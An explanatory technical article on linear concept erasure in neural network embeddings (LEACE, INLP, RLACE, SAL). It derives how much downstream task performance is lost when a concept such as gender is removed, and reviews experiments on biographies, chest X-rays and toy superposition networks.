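# What Is Lost When a Concept Is Removed from a Neural Representation: Estimating, Measuring and Reducing the Damage to Downstream Tasks

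## Concept directions and what it means to remove one

Concept erasure methods edit the internal vectors of a neural network so that a chosen property of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes, no longer shows up in them. Most methods delete a few directions from the vector space. Other properties usually have some component along those directions, so the edit damages them too. The severity of the damage depends on why the properties overlap and what people use the vectors for afterwards.

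### Reading a concept off a vector

A network turns each input into a list of d numbers, x, called the input's representation or embedding. In the base version of BERT, a Google language model used in much of this research, d is 768. The list can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space. To test whether x contains information about some property z, researchers train a probe, a separate model that predicts z from x. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the d numbers plus a constant, so its output depends only on how far x extends along one direction (or a few, if z has several classes).

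Covariance also measures straight-line relationships. The covariance of a coordinate of x with z is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the coordinate tends to be high when z is high, and zero if there is no linear trend. The covariances of all d coordinates form a vector, Cov(x, z), which gives a direction in the space. When z has two values, this direction runs from the average of one class to the average of the other.

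Linear probes work surprisingly often. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects the later evidence of directions for gender, plurality and translation in the language model LLaMA2 7B, for the sentiment of movie reviews in GPT2-small, and for the latitude and longitude of places in several models. Results depend heavily on exactly how the concept is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

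Not every concept corresponds to a single direction. Days of the week lie on a circle in GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, so they take up a plane. Some relations, such as the one between a company and its CEO, showed no linear form in the models researchers checked. Lee and colleagues conclude that calling a concept linear is only meaningful for a given model, layer, concept definition and dataset. Anyone planning to erase a concept therefore has to check whether it is linear in their own setting.

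### Why people delete concepts

Fairness was the first big motive for removing concepts. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted to keep hiring and loan decisions from depending on an applicant's race, gender or age. Their procedure inserts an erasure step just before the last layer of a trained classifier, then retrains that layer on the edited vectors.

Other researchers delete a concept to learn whether a network uses it, because a successful probe only shows that the information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the task. More recently, *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased one direction for negation from BERT's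 layer 11, which shrank the distances between minimally different sentences by a relative 0.099, compared with 0.001 for a random deletion of matched size.

A third use is improving search and clustering. If a collection mixes German and French documents, the embeddings may group by language before topic. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) erased language and document source from such embeddings. In one multilingual search task, the share of queries whose correct match came first rose from 0.18 to 0.83. They note that erasure can also distort the remaining content, but in their tests the gain was clearly larger than the distortion.

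### Projections and linear guardedness

The tool for deletion is a projection, a matrix P that has no further effect when applied a second time (P² = P). Its kernel is the set of directions that P sends to zero, and its range is the subspace that contains the edited vectors. Suppose the kernel is the vertical axis of a plane. An orthogonal projection moves the point (a, b) to (a, 0), while an oblique projection might move it to (a, a), on a sloping line. Both remove b completely, since neither output depends on it, but they move the point to different places.

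What should the kernel contain? The usual target is linear guardedness, which holds when no linear predictor of z from the edited vectors beats a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- the vectors linearly guard z;
- every class of z has the same mean vector;
- every coordinate of the vectors has zero covariance with z.

For any linear predictor b + Wx and any loss function that is convex in the prediction, as the standard training losses are, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss within class z is at least the loss on the average prediction, b + W·E[x | z]. If all classes share the same mean μ, this average prediction is b + Wμ for every class. Always guessing the constant b + Wμ therefore does at least as well as using the linear predictor.

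For the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Then the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in W must be zero at that constant. Written out, the slope for class i is a nonzero factor times the difference between the mean of x inside the class and the mean outside it, so the difference has to be zero. Covariance then follows from one line of algebra. If z_j is 1 for members of class j and 0 otherwise,

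Cov(x_i, z_j) = P(z = j) · (E[x_i | z = j] − E[x_i]),

and this vanishes exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

The theorem implies that a projection P achieves guardedness if and only if its kernel contains the columns of Cov(x, z), because Cov(Px, z) = P·Cov(x, z). Erasing a concept with two values therefore requires removing one direction, and erasing one with k classes requires removing at most k − 1. Belrose and colleagues had to remove only 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. The condition does not determine the range of P.

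The phrase "beats a constant guess" refers here to convex losses, whereas the original definition in *Null It Out* refers to accuracy. A linear classifier can beat a constant guess on accuracy even when none can on convex loss. For example, suppose all of class A is at 0, while 90% of class B is at −1 and 10% is at 9. Both means are 0, yet a cutoff at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. Ordinary training on a convex loss would not find that cutoff. Guardedness also describes a dataset as a whole, and may not hold within a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a set of biographies can be guarded for gender overall while a linear classifier still recovers gender among the nurses.

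### What a deletion does to a neighboring direction

Picture a plane in which the concept's direction u points straight up. A second property has direction v, which leans: partly up, partly to the right. Both arrows have length 1, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. Then

v = c·u + √(1 − c²)·w,

where w points to the right. Deleting u flattens the plane onto the horizontal axis. The upward part of v disappears and the rightward part stays, so v keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its squared length. At c = 0.1 that is 99%, at c = 0.5 it is 75%, and at c = 0.9 only 19%.

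A shorter arrow does not always mean lost information. If a frozen readout, which keeps its weights from before the edit, measures the second property along v, its response to that property drops to 1 − c² of the old value. A refitted readout, retrained on the edited vectors, can scale the signal back up. It recovers the property perfectly if nothing else lies along w, but the rescaling also amplifies any noise there.

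A projection leaves a readout unchanged if the readout is perpendicular to the projection's kernel, so the damage falls on readouts that had some weight on the deleted directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two things that people often call a feature's "direction". The representation vector is the direction in which x moves when the feature gets stronger, and the probe vector is the direction along which one measures the feature. In the paper's example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, but each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector, so both probes read their features without error. Deleting the happy representation vector therefore shortens the cat representation vector but doesn't change the cat probe's output.

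### Two sources of loss

Suppose that x is a sum of features, each multiplied by its representation vector: z·a_z for the concept, y·a_y for the property a downstream user wants to predict, and further terms uncorrelated with z. The direction that guardedness requires one to delete is then

Cov(x, z) = Var(z)·a_z + Cov(y, z)·a_y.

This formula separates two reasons for losing y. The first term contributes to the loss only if a_z and a_y are not perpendicular, which can happen even when the two properties are unrelated. The second term appears when z and y are correlated in the world.

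The first source of damage is correlation between the concept z and the task label y. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of a classifier that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing gender can also harm the prediction of profession. In a simple case, x = z·a_z + y·a_y, where a_z and a_y are perpendicular unit vectors, and z and y have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The deleted direction is a_z + ρ·a_y, and an orthogonal projection leaves, up to scale, y − ρz, which is the part of y that a linear prediction from z misses. The best linear predictor of y explained all of its variance before the projection and explains 1 − ρ² of it afterwards, a loss of a quarter when ρ = 0.5. No other choice of projection can recover this loss, because every linear function of guarded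 vectors has zero covariance with z.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example of this, a toy language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so the verb alone determines number. If the true number axis were deleted, the axis that encodes the verb would still carry all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing that information entirely would require deleting the verb axis too, which would leave nothing in the representation.

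Researchers disagree on whether this kind of loss is a failure of the method. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, think it is. They describe a plane with profession on one axis and gender on the other. If the two are correlated, a trained gender probe can put some weight on profession, even when the gender axis alone separates the genders perfectly. Removing the probe's direction then mixes the two axes, and some people end up on the wrong side of the profession boundary. The weight on profession is a mistake if the goal is to remove only the features that gender itself causes, but some is necessary if the goal is to stop any linear predictor from recovering gender, because profession predicts gender. Guerner and colleagues lean toward the first goal, and score an erasure as though the concept's part of the vector varied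 independently of the rest.

The other source of loss is crowding. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five in a pentagon. Superposition works because rarely active features seldom interfere with each other.

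Under superposition, removing one feature's direction also damages other features, even if the features are uncorrelated. Removing one arrow of an opposite pair removes its partner completely, since c = −1. Removing one arrow of the pentagon leaves its two neighbors with 90% of their squared length and the other two with 35%, and all four now lie on a single line.

Large models have far more than two dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store all the features and read each with a linear probe. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with layer width. Their construction uses random, nearly perpendicular vectors. The average squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/d, or about 0.13% at BERT's width, so deleting one random direction would barely affect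 any given feature.

That is reassuring only if features in trained networks sit at random angles, which is not guaranteed. Garg and colleagues also construct cases in which all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction and linear probes still read every feature accurately. Determining the damage from a given deletion therefore requires measuring the actual representation. More dimensions or better-placed features can reduce the loss from crowding, but not the loss from correlation.

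### What linear guardedness leaves behind

Making the class means equal stops linear predictors but not nonlinear ones. Suppose half of class A is at −1, the other half is at +1, and all of class B is at 0. Both means are 0, but squaring the coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The same thing happens with real embeddings. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still predicted it correctly 85.0% of the time.

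The predictions of a downstream linear classifier can reveal a concept even after it has been erased from the vectors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class classifier fitted on guarded vectors cannot leak the erased concept. With more than two classes, the predictions can leak the concept, and in the worst case they reveal it completely.

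Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering the concept without badly damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Nonlinear removal remains an active, separate line of research, with recent work in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026).

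## Estimating the loss before removing anything

Two ordinary regressions on the unedited vectors are enough to estimate how much a refitted linear readout will lose. One predicts the task label y from the representation x, and the other predicts the concept z from x. The more strongly the two sets of predictions are correlated, the more of the task signal is lost when the concept is removed.

### A formula for refitted readouts

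Call the best linear predictions ŷ and ẑ, where "best" means smallest mean squared error. Let R² be the share of y's variance that ŷ explains, and let r be the correlation between ŷ and ẑ. If a projection P deletes the direction Cov(x, z) and nothing else, the R² of a refitted readout falls to

R²(1 − r²).

The proof uses only least squares. We assume that every variable has mean zero. A readout of the edited vectors computes w·Px for some weights w, which equals v·x with v = Pᵀw, so it is also a readout of the original vectors. Because P sends Cov(x, z) and only its multiples to zero, the vectors v that can be written this way are exactly those perpendicular to Cov(x, z). Since Cov(v·x, z) = v·Cov(x, z), the readouts available after the edit are exactly the linear functions of x that are uncorrelated with z. This is *LEACE*'s zero-covariance condition, stated in terms of readouts.

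The part of z that ẑ misses is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, or else ẑ could be improved. "Uncorrelated with z" and "uncorrelated with ẑ" therefore mean the same thing for a readout. Now split the task prediction into a multiple of ẑ and a remainder:

ŷ = b·ẑ + e, with b = Cov(ŷ, ẑ)/Var(ẑ).

The remainder e survives the removal because it is uncorrelated with ẑ, but the term b·ẑ does not. No surviving readout correlates with b·ẑ, so none can replace it, and the best remaining predictor of y is e. Since b·ẑ accounted for a share r² of ŷ's variance, e accounts for the remaining 1 − r².

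The number r is also the cosine of the angle between Cov(x, y) and Cov(x, z) after whitening, a linear rescaling that gives x the same variance in every direction. Without whitening, the cosine can differ from r. For example, suppose x has two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and y covaries only with the first and z only with the second. The two covariance vectors are at right angles, but r = −0.5, and deleting the concept removes a quarter of the task's R².

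The estimate works the same way for a concept with several components, such as a language label with three values. The surviving readouts must be uncorrelated with every component, so ŷ loses everything that the concept predictions jointly explain. The loss is therefore the R-squared from regressing ŷ on all the concept predictions, which replaces r². If two concept predictions are uncorrelated with each other and correlate with ŷ at 0.3 and 0.4, the loss is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

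### What the formula means for accuracy

Suppose R² = 0.50 and r = 0.6. The edit removes 36% of the explained variance, and R² falls to 0.32.

Most users care about accuracy rather than R². If y has two equally common classes, and x is Gaussian with the same covariance in both, the best linear classifier has accuracy Φ(√(R²/(1 − R²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives Φ(1), or 84.1%, at R² = 0.50 and Φ(0.686), or 75.4%, at R² = 0.32. Real embeddings are only roughly Gaussian, so the conversion is approximate.

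| r | Share of R² lost | Accuracy if it was 84.1% (R² = 0.50) | Accuracy if it was 99.9% (R² = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 83.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 82.0% | 98.3% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 75.4% | 87.8% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 62.7% | 67.5% |

Because the loss grows with the square of r, weak overlap causes little loss. At r = 0.1, even a very accurate classifier loses almost no accuracy. At r = 0.6, the accurate classifier loses 12 points and the mediocre one loses about 9.

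The closest published result to the formula is a limit from Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*. It applies to any edit, linear or not, after which the average of z is the same for every value of the edited vector. If the original input determines both y and z exactly, no predictor can explain more than 1 − ρ² of y's variance after such an edit, where ρ is the correlation between the labels y and z. The formula above gives the same number in that case, since perfect predictions have R² = 1 and r = ρ. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some edit reaches the limit when the features are Gaussian.

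The unavoidable loss is often small. In a dataset of 1,823 law students, Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply a ρ² of about 0.03 between gender and undergraduate grades, so a representation can hide gender and lose only about 3% of the variance in grades. For yes-or-no labels, they prove a similar limit measured in bits. In US census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. Hiding gender completely leaves at most 0.628 of the roughly 0.8 bits of information about who earned that much.

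### Why the choice of projection often doesn't matter

The derivation uses only the kernel of P, not its range, so the formula gives the same loss for LEACE and a method called SPLINCE, which both delete the same direction. LEACE moves the vectors as little as possible, while SPLINCE keeps their covariance with the task label.

Holstege and colleagues prove the stronger result that if two projections have the same kernel, the readouts refitted after each one make identical predictions on every input. The theorem covers models that use x only through a weighted sum, such as linear and logistic regression, as long as the training loss has a single minimum and no regularization.

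This holds because the two projections, P_A and P_B, have the same kernel. If P_A gives two inputs the same output, their difference lies in that kernel, so P_B also gives them the same output. Each edited version of the data therefore determines the other through an invertible linear map. Any readout of one version has a counterpart on the other that makes the same predictions, and training finds the same best predictions on both.

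In the plane from the previous section, the orthogonal projection sent the point (a, b) to (a, 0) and the oblique projection sent it to (a, a). A readout with weight 2 on the first coordinate outputs 2a from (a, 0), and a readout with weight 1 on each coordinate outputs 2a from (a, a).

A drop in the covariance between the vectors and the task label is therefore a poor measure of damage for anyone who plans to refit. Holstege and colleagues built a set of short biographies in which being a professor matched being male in 90% of cases. LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance between the vectors and the profession label, an orthogonal projection left 0.1%, and SPLINCE left all of it, but refitting without regularization would give the same predictions from all three.

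The theorem fails in two practical cases.

**The refit uses regularization.** Most classifiers add a penalty on large weights, often the sum of their squares. In the example above, the readout of (a, 0) has weights 2 and 0, for a penalty of 4, while the equivalent readout of (a, a) has weights 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. The penalty therefore discourages the same predictions more strongly in the first version. In the biographies, Holstege and colleagues found that the gaps in accuracy between SPLINCE and the other projections shrank as they weakened the penalty, and could not be distinguished from zero at the weakest setting.

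**The readout stays frozen.** Its old weights cannot adapt to the projection's new range. On the full biography dataset, with 28 professions, the original classifier was 81.3% accurate. With its last layer frozen, accuracy fell to 78.4% after an orthogonal projection but only to 81.1% after LEACE or SPLINCE. After the last layer was retrained with some regularization, the accuracies of all three methods were within about 0.2 points of each other.

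The second case has one exception, which is a frozen least-squares readout after LEACE. LEACE subtracts from x the part that ẑ predicts, so the readout outputs ŷ − b·ẑ. This is already the best predictor that survives the removal, so the formula holds without a refit. That isn't guaranteed for other readouts, including the later layers of a network.

### Testing a forecast on images

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether estimates made in advance match what happens. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, and derives its own forecast of AUROC.

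Suppose a linear score separates positives from negatives by a distance d within each concept group. If the share of positives is higher in group 1 than in group 0 by β, the average score in group 1 would be higher by βd. Guardedness requires the group averages to be equal, so the scores in group 1 have to shift down by βd relative to group 0. A positive from group 1 then scores only (1 − β)d above a negative from group 0. A positive from group 0 scores (1 + β)d above a negative from group 1, but these pairs are less common when β is positive.

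If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these distances can be converted into AUROC. With β = 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.90 within each group, AUROC drops to about 0.74 for the common comparisons and rises to about 0.97 for the rarer ones. The calculation can be done before the edit, provided that the edit doesn't change the rankings within each group.

He and colleagues tested the forecast on 85 pairs of attributes in a dataset of celebrity faces, using four image encoders. They fitted LEACE to hide one attribute and measured how well a refitted linear readout predicted the other. For comparisons across groups, the forecast was off by about 0.003 AUROC on average and explained 92–96% of the variation in losses between pairs. A regression on the size of β alone explained 41–53%. Forecasting the loss therefore requires knowing both how strongly the two labels go together and how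 well the vectors separate the task classes.

They also tested a harder case, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, against 11% of those without, so β was 0.77. After LEACE hid the tube, the AUROC of a refitted linear readout fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The damage was worst for patients already under treatment, where the AUROC for distinguishing their images from those with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61.

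The total loss was 0.176, of which 0.128 came from comparisons across groups and 0.048 from worse rankings within groups. The forecast was designed to cover only the loss across groups. At 0.146, it was somewhat too high, because an eraser fitted on one set of patients removes the concept only approximately from another. The R² formula covers both kinds of loss, but in units that fewer people use.

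Neither estimate applies to nonlinear readouts. Editing the same X-ray vectors lowered the score of a small neural network trained on them only from 0.918 to 0.897. He and colleagues conclude that LEACE makes the link between tube and diagnosis unavailable to linear readouts without removing it, so most of the loss occurs in linear readouts.

### When two features share an axis

Tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together, so the X-ray result combines the effects of correlation and crowding. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) isolate crowding in *Hidden, Not Deleted* by using statistically independent features.

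They start with a geometric question. Let the concept have unit direction u and a second property unit direction v, with cosine c between them. Can a linear map delete u completely and keep v exactly as it was? Split v, as before, into c·u and √(1 − c²)·w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to u. A map P that sends u to zero must turn √(1 − c²)·w into v, which has length 1. It therefore has to stretch w by a factor of

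1/√(1 − c²).

Samanta and colleagues give a map that meets both requirements with the smallest possible norm (the most it stretches any vector). This norm is 1.15 at c = 0.5, 2.3 at c = 0.9 and 7.1 at c = 0.99. No map can meet both requirements when v points exactly opposite to u.

They also show that when c = 0.9, a map that deletes u completely without stretching any vector must move v by at least 56% of its length.

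How much the stretching hurts depends on the noise along w. Suppose x = z·a_z + y·a_y plus equal noise in every direction, where y and z are uncorrelated with variance 1 and their representation vectors have cosine 0.9. If the noise variance is 0.01, the formula gives r = 0.04, and a refitted readout loses 0.2% of its R². With the same vectors but a noise variance of 1, r = 0.76 and the readout loses 57%. Crowding therefore hurts a refitted readout only when noise already keeps it from separating the two properties before the removal.

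Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in 30 small networks. Each network compressed 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed the features. Every feature was present 10% of the time, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. They fixed the directions of two features, A and B, to be exactly opposite, then fitted LEACE to hide whether B was present, with the rest of the network frozen.

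The edit hid B, lowering its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.502. It also raised the mean squared error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0440, slightly worse than the error of about 0.0413 from always answering zero. The average error over all 15 features other than B rose much less, from 0.0228 to 0.0270.

Refitting would not have recovered A. A contributed to the vector only along the deleted axis, so ŷ and ẑ are perfectly negatively correlated (r = −1), and the formula predicts a total loss. The labels have zero correlation, so crowding accounts for all of the loss. Shrinking the output weights for B by a factor of 17 left the error on A at 0.0203, but B stayed as readable as before.

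Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 more networks, without fixing any directions, to see how often two features end up on one axis. A and B ended up nearly opposite (a cosine below −0.9) in 13 of 240 runs when features appeared independently, and in 116 of 240 when A and B never appeared together. These are toy networks with few dimensions, so the rates are weak evidence about large models, but they suggest checking most carefully the properties that rarely occur together.

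### Making the estimate

A practitioner with labels for both y and z can do all of this before editing anything:

1. Split the data, keeping everything from one source (a patient or an author, say) on the same side. On the training part, fit one least-squares regression for y and one for z, coding two-valued labels as 0 and 1.
2. Apply both regressions to the held-out part. Compute R² for y, and the correlation r between the two sets of predictions.
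3. Multiply R² by 1 − r². This is the estimate for a refitted linear readout.
4. Compute ρ, the correlation between the labels, and compare it with r.

Held-out data matter because a regression on 768 coordinates can fit a lot of noise. With only a few thousand examples, R² on the training data will be much too high, and r will partly reflect noise that the two regressions share. Repeating the procedure over several splits shows how stable r is.

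The last step helps to distinguish loss caused by correlation from loss caused by crowding. Correlation alone caps the R² of any linear readout of guarded vectors at 1 − ρ². In the chest X-rays, the published counts give a ρ of about 0.54, so the cap is about 0.71, and a better encoder can't raise it.

If both regressions are nearly perfect, r must be close to ρ, and correlation explains nearly all of the loss. If ρ is close to zero and r is not, the two properties share directions, as in the networks with opposite features.

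The case in between is easy to misread, because r can exceed ρ without any crowding. In the additive model with perpendicular representation vectors, a noise variance of 1 and ρ = 0.3, the formula gives r = 0.44, so the loss is 19% of R² rather than the 9% expected from ρ². Noise makes y hard to read directly, so the best predictor of y also uses the concept's features, which the edit removes. Less noise in the features would shrink this part of the loss, but rearranging the directions would not.

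To tell whether a large r comes from correlated labels or shared directions, we can weight each example by P(y)·P(z)/P(y, z), which makes the labels independent, then refit both regressions and recompute r with the same weights. In the example just given, r drops to zero. If r stays large in real data, the likely cause is shared directions.

He and colleagues offer a check for two-valued labels that takes less computation. They split Cov(x, z) into its average within the task classes and a term along the difference between the task class means. In the additive model, the within-class part points along a_z, with the influence of y removed. Swapping the roles of y and z gives the direction of a_y, and the cosine between a_y and a_z is the c of the norm bound.

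Both checks need examples of every combination of labels. Only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax, and rebalancing would count each of them about seven times. With so few cases, the recomputed r could easily be off by more than the difference it is supposed to reveal.

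## Choosing which directions to delete

The estimate in the previous section applies to an edit that deletes only Cov(x, z). Many edits delete much more, and every extra direction may carry information useful for the task. One widely used method deleted 300 directions to hide gender, although deleting one is enough to hide a two-valued concept from linear predictors.

### Iterative nullspace projection

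That method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict z from the current vectors.
2. Project the vectors orthogonally onto the nullspace of the classifier's weights, which is the set of directions it ignores.

After the projection, that classifier gives the same output for every input. A new classifier can usually still predict z from what remains, so the procedure repeats until no classifier predicts z better than guessing its most common value. If z has two values, each round removes one dimension.

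INLP improved on choosing directions by hand. Earlier work deleted differences between word pairs, such as "he" minus "she". After Ravfogel and colleagues deleted ten such differences from GloVe, a linear classifier could still sort words by gender association with 80.7% accuracy. After ten rounds of INLP, accuracy was 54.4%.

"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) ran 35 rounds of deletion on GloVe vectors and 300 on BERT's vectors for short biographies, where accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. It also tested a set of tweets, where the concept was whether the author wrote in African American English and the task was to predict sentiment. The loss grew with the correlation between the two. With no correlation, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African American English, it fell from 84% to 67%.

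Some of that second drop was unavoidable. The labels had a correlation of 0.6, and the table in the previous section gives an accuracy of about 75% for r = 0.6. Over-removal may explain the remaining 8 points, although r could also have been higher than the label correlation.

### Erasure as a game

INLP finds the best linear predictor of z and deletes the directions it uses. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) instead looked for the deletion that leaves the best remaining linear predictor as weak as possible. They described this as a game in which one player chooses a linear predictor to minimize the loss on z, and the other chooses an orthogonal projection that deletes k directions to maximize that loss.

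For least-squares regression on a single number z, the solution is to delete the direction Cov(x, z), after which the predictor can do no better than a constant. Ravfogel et al. found no closed-form solution for classification. Searching over projections directly is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Their method, RLACE, therefore searches over all such averages, alternating small steps that lower the predictor's loss with small steps that raise it. In all of their experiments, deleting one direction was enough.

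The theorem from *LEACE* explains this. Any projection that leaves logistic regression no better than a constant predictor must have Cov(x, z) in its kernel, so if it deletes only one direction, that direction must be Cov(x, z). RLACE therefore searches numerically for a direction that can be computed directly as Cov(x, z).

### The smallest kernel that hides a concept

For a concept with two values, the formula is

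Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where p is the share of examples with z = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. Subtracting one mean from the other gives the direction to delete. For k classes, the columns of Cov(x, z) add up to zero, which is why they span at most k − 1 dimensions.

By the same theorem, every guarding projection deletes at least this column space. Deleting more directions reduces the set of available readouts, so it can never improve the fit of a refitted linear readout.

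*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) uses this column space in a method called SAL. A singular value decomposition of Cov(x, z) ranks the directions by how strongly they covary with z, and SAL deletes the top ones. On BERT vectors for biographies, deleting two directions lowered profession accuracy from 80% to 78%, while INLP lowered it to 69%. SAL took 0.35 seconds to find the directions, and INLP took 35 minutes.

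One of their results seems to contradict the theory. Deleting the top direction from GloVe left gender perfectly readable, and accuracy fell to 50.2% only after they deleted a second. This is probably because the vectors were not centered. If z has one column per class and x has a nonzero mean, the top singular vector can mostly point along that mean. Subtracting the means before computing the column space should prevent this.

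### Why INLP deletes too much

A classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from Cov(x, z). For least squares, the weights are Σ⁻¹Cov(x, z), where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. The two directions agree if x has the same variance in every direction, but generally not otherwise.

In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the coordinates have correlation 0.5, y covaries only with the first and z only with the second. Cov(x, z) points along (0, 1), but the weights for predicting z point along (−1, 2), because subtracting some of the first coordinate cancels noise in the second. Deleting (−1, 2) leaves the direction (2, 1), which still covaries with z. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining direction.

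| Deletion | R² for the concept, as a share of the original | R² for the task, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Cov(x, z) | 0% | 75% |
| One round of INLP | 11% | 43% |
| Two rounds of INLP | 0% | 0% |

Ravfogel and colleagues compared RLACE and INLP on BERT vectors of biographies, after compressing the vectors to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right 53.5% of the time.

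| Edit | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Deleting 100 directions chosen by INLP lowered accuracy about four times as much as deleting 100 chosen by RLACE, so the damage depends on which directions are deleted as well as how many. INLP picks each direction because it helps to predict gender, and in these data profession also predicts gender. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, however, 100 rounds of INLP lowered accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.0%.

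The one benefit of the extra deletions was a slightly smaller gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their true profession. The typical gap was 0.145 before any edit, 0.109 after RLACE deleted one direction, and 0.099 after 100 rounds of INLP. A user who cares more about that gap than about guardedness might accept some over-removal, but would lose 7 points of accuracy for a small gain.

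INLP can also reduce task accuracy when the concept and task are unrelated. Shao and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with dialect labels for only 5,000 tweets. When dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 57%, while SAL left it at 76%. With so few labels, each INLP classifier probably fitted a lot of noise, so INLP deleted directions that had little to do with dialect.

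*Null It Out* gives one good reason for deleting more than one direction, which is to hide gender within professions as well as overall. For this purpose, it trained each round's classifier for the biographies on people from a single profession. But hiding gender within each of the 28 professions requires deleting at most 28 directions, one difference of means per profession. Hiding it overall adds at most one more, for a total of at most 29, far fewer than 300.

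### Damage to neighboring concepts

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tested whether they could remove BERT's distinctions between verb forms without harming its ability to recognize verbs. They searched for the smallest subspace from which a small neural network could still predict the forms. This subspace had three dimensions, and they projected it out of BERT's last layer. They then masked the main verb in test sentences and added up the probabilities BERT assigned to all verbs.

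The total was 0.54 before the edit, 0.50 after Hernandez and Andreas's edit and 0.38 after INLP. When they did the same for nouns, the totals were 0.85, 0.82 and 0.74. They conclude that INLP is more destructive because it also harms the distinction between verbs and other words.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to INLP. The labels gave each verb form its own tag and put all other words into one class, so hiding the labels completely also means hiding whether a word is a verb. The three-dimensional edit did less damage partly because it was not designed to hide the labels from every linear predictor.

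A subspace can be sufficient for predicting a concept without being the only place where the concept appears. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Ravfogel, the lead author of *Null It Out*, pointed out that projecting all the vectors onto a trained classifier's weight direction leaves its accuracy unchanged, because the classifier uses nothing else. But deleting that direction can leave part of the concept behind. In the two-coordinate example, the direction (−1, 2) predicts z as well as the whole plane does, yet deleting it leaves 11% of the concept's R². Ravfogel also noted that RLACE affects the representation less than INLP because it removes only one dimension.

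### The number of rounds does not measure a concept's size

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) proves that neither the number of rounds nor the total number of deleted dimensions can measure how many dimensions a network devotes to a concept, because both can change when one rewrites the same vectors in different coordinates. *Null It Out* had concluded from the many rounds that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, and other researchers have also used one or the other number as such a measure.

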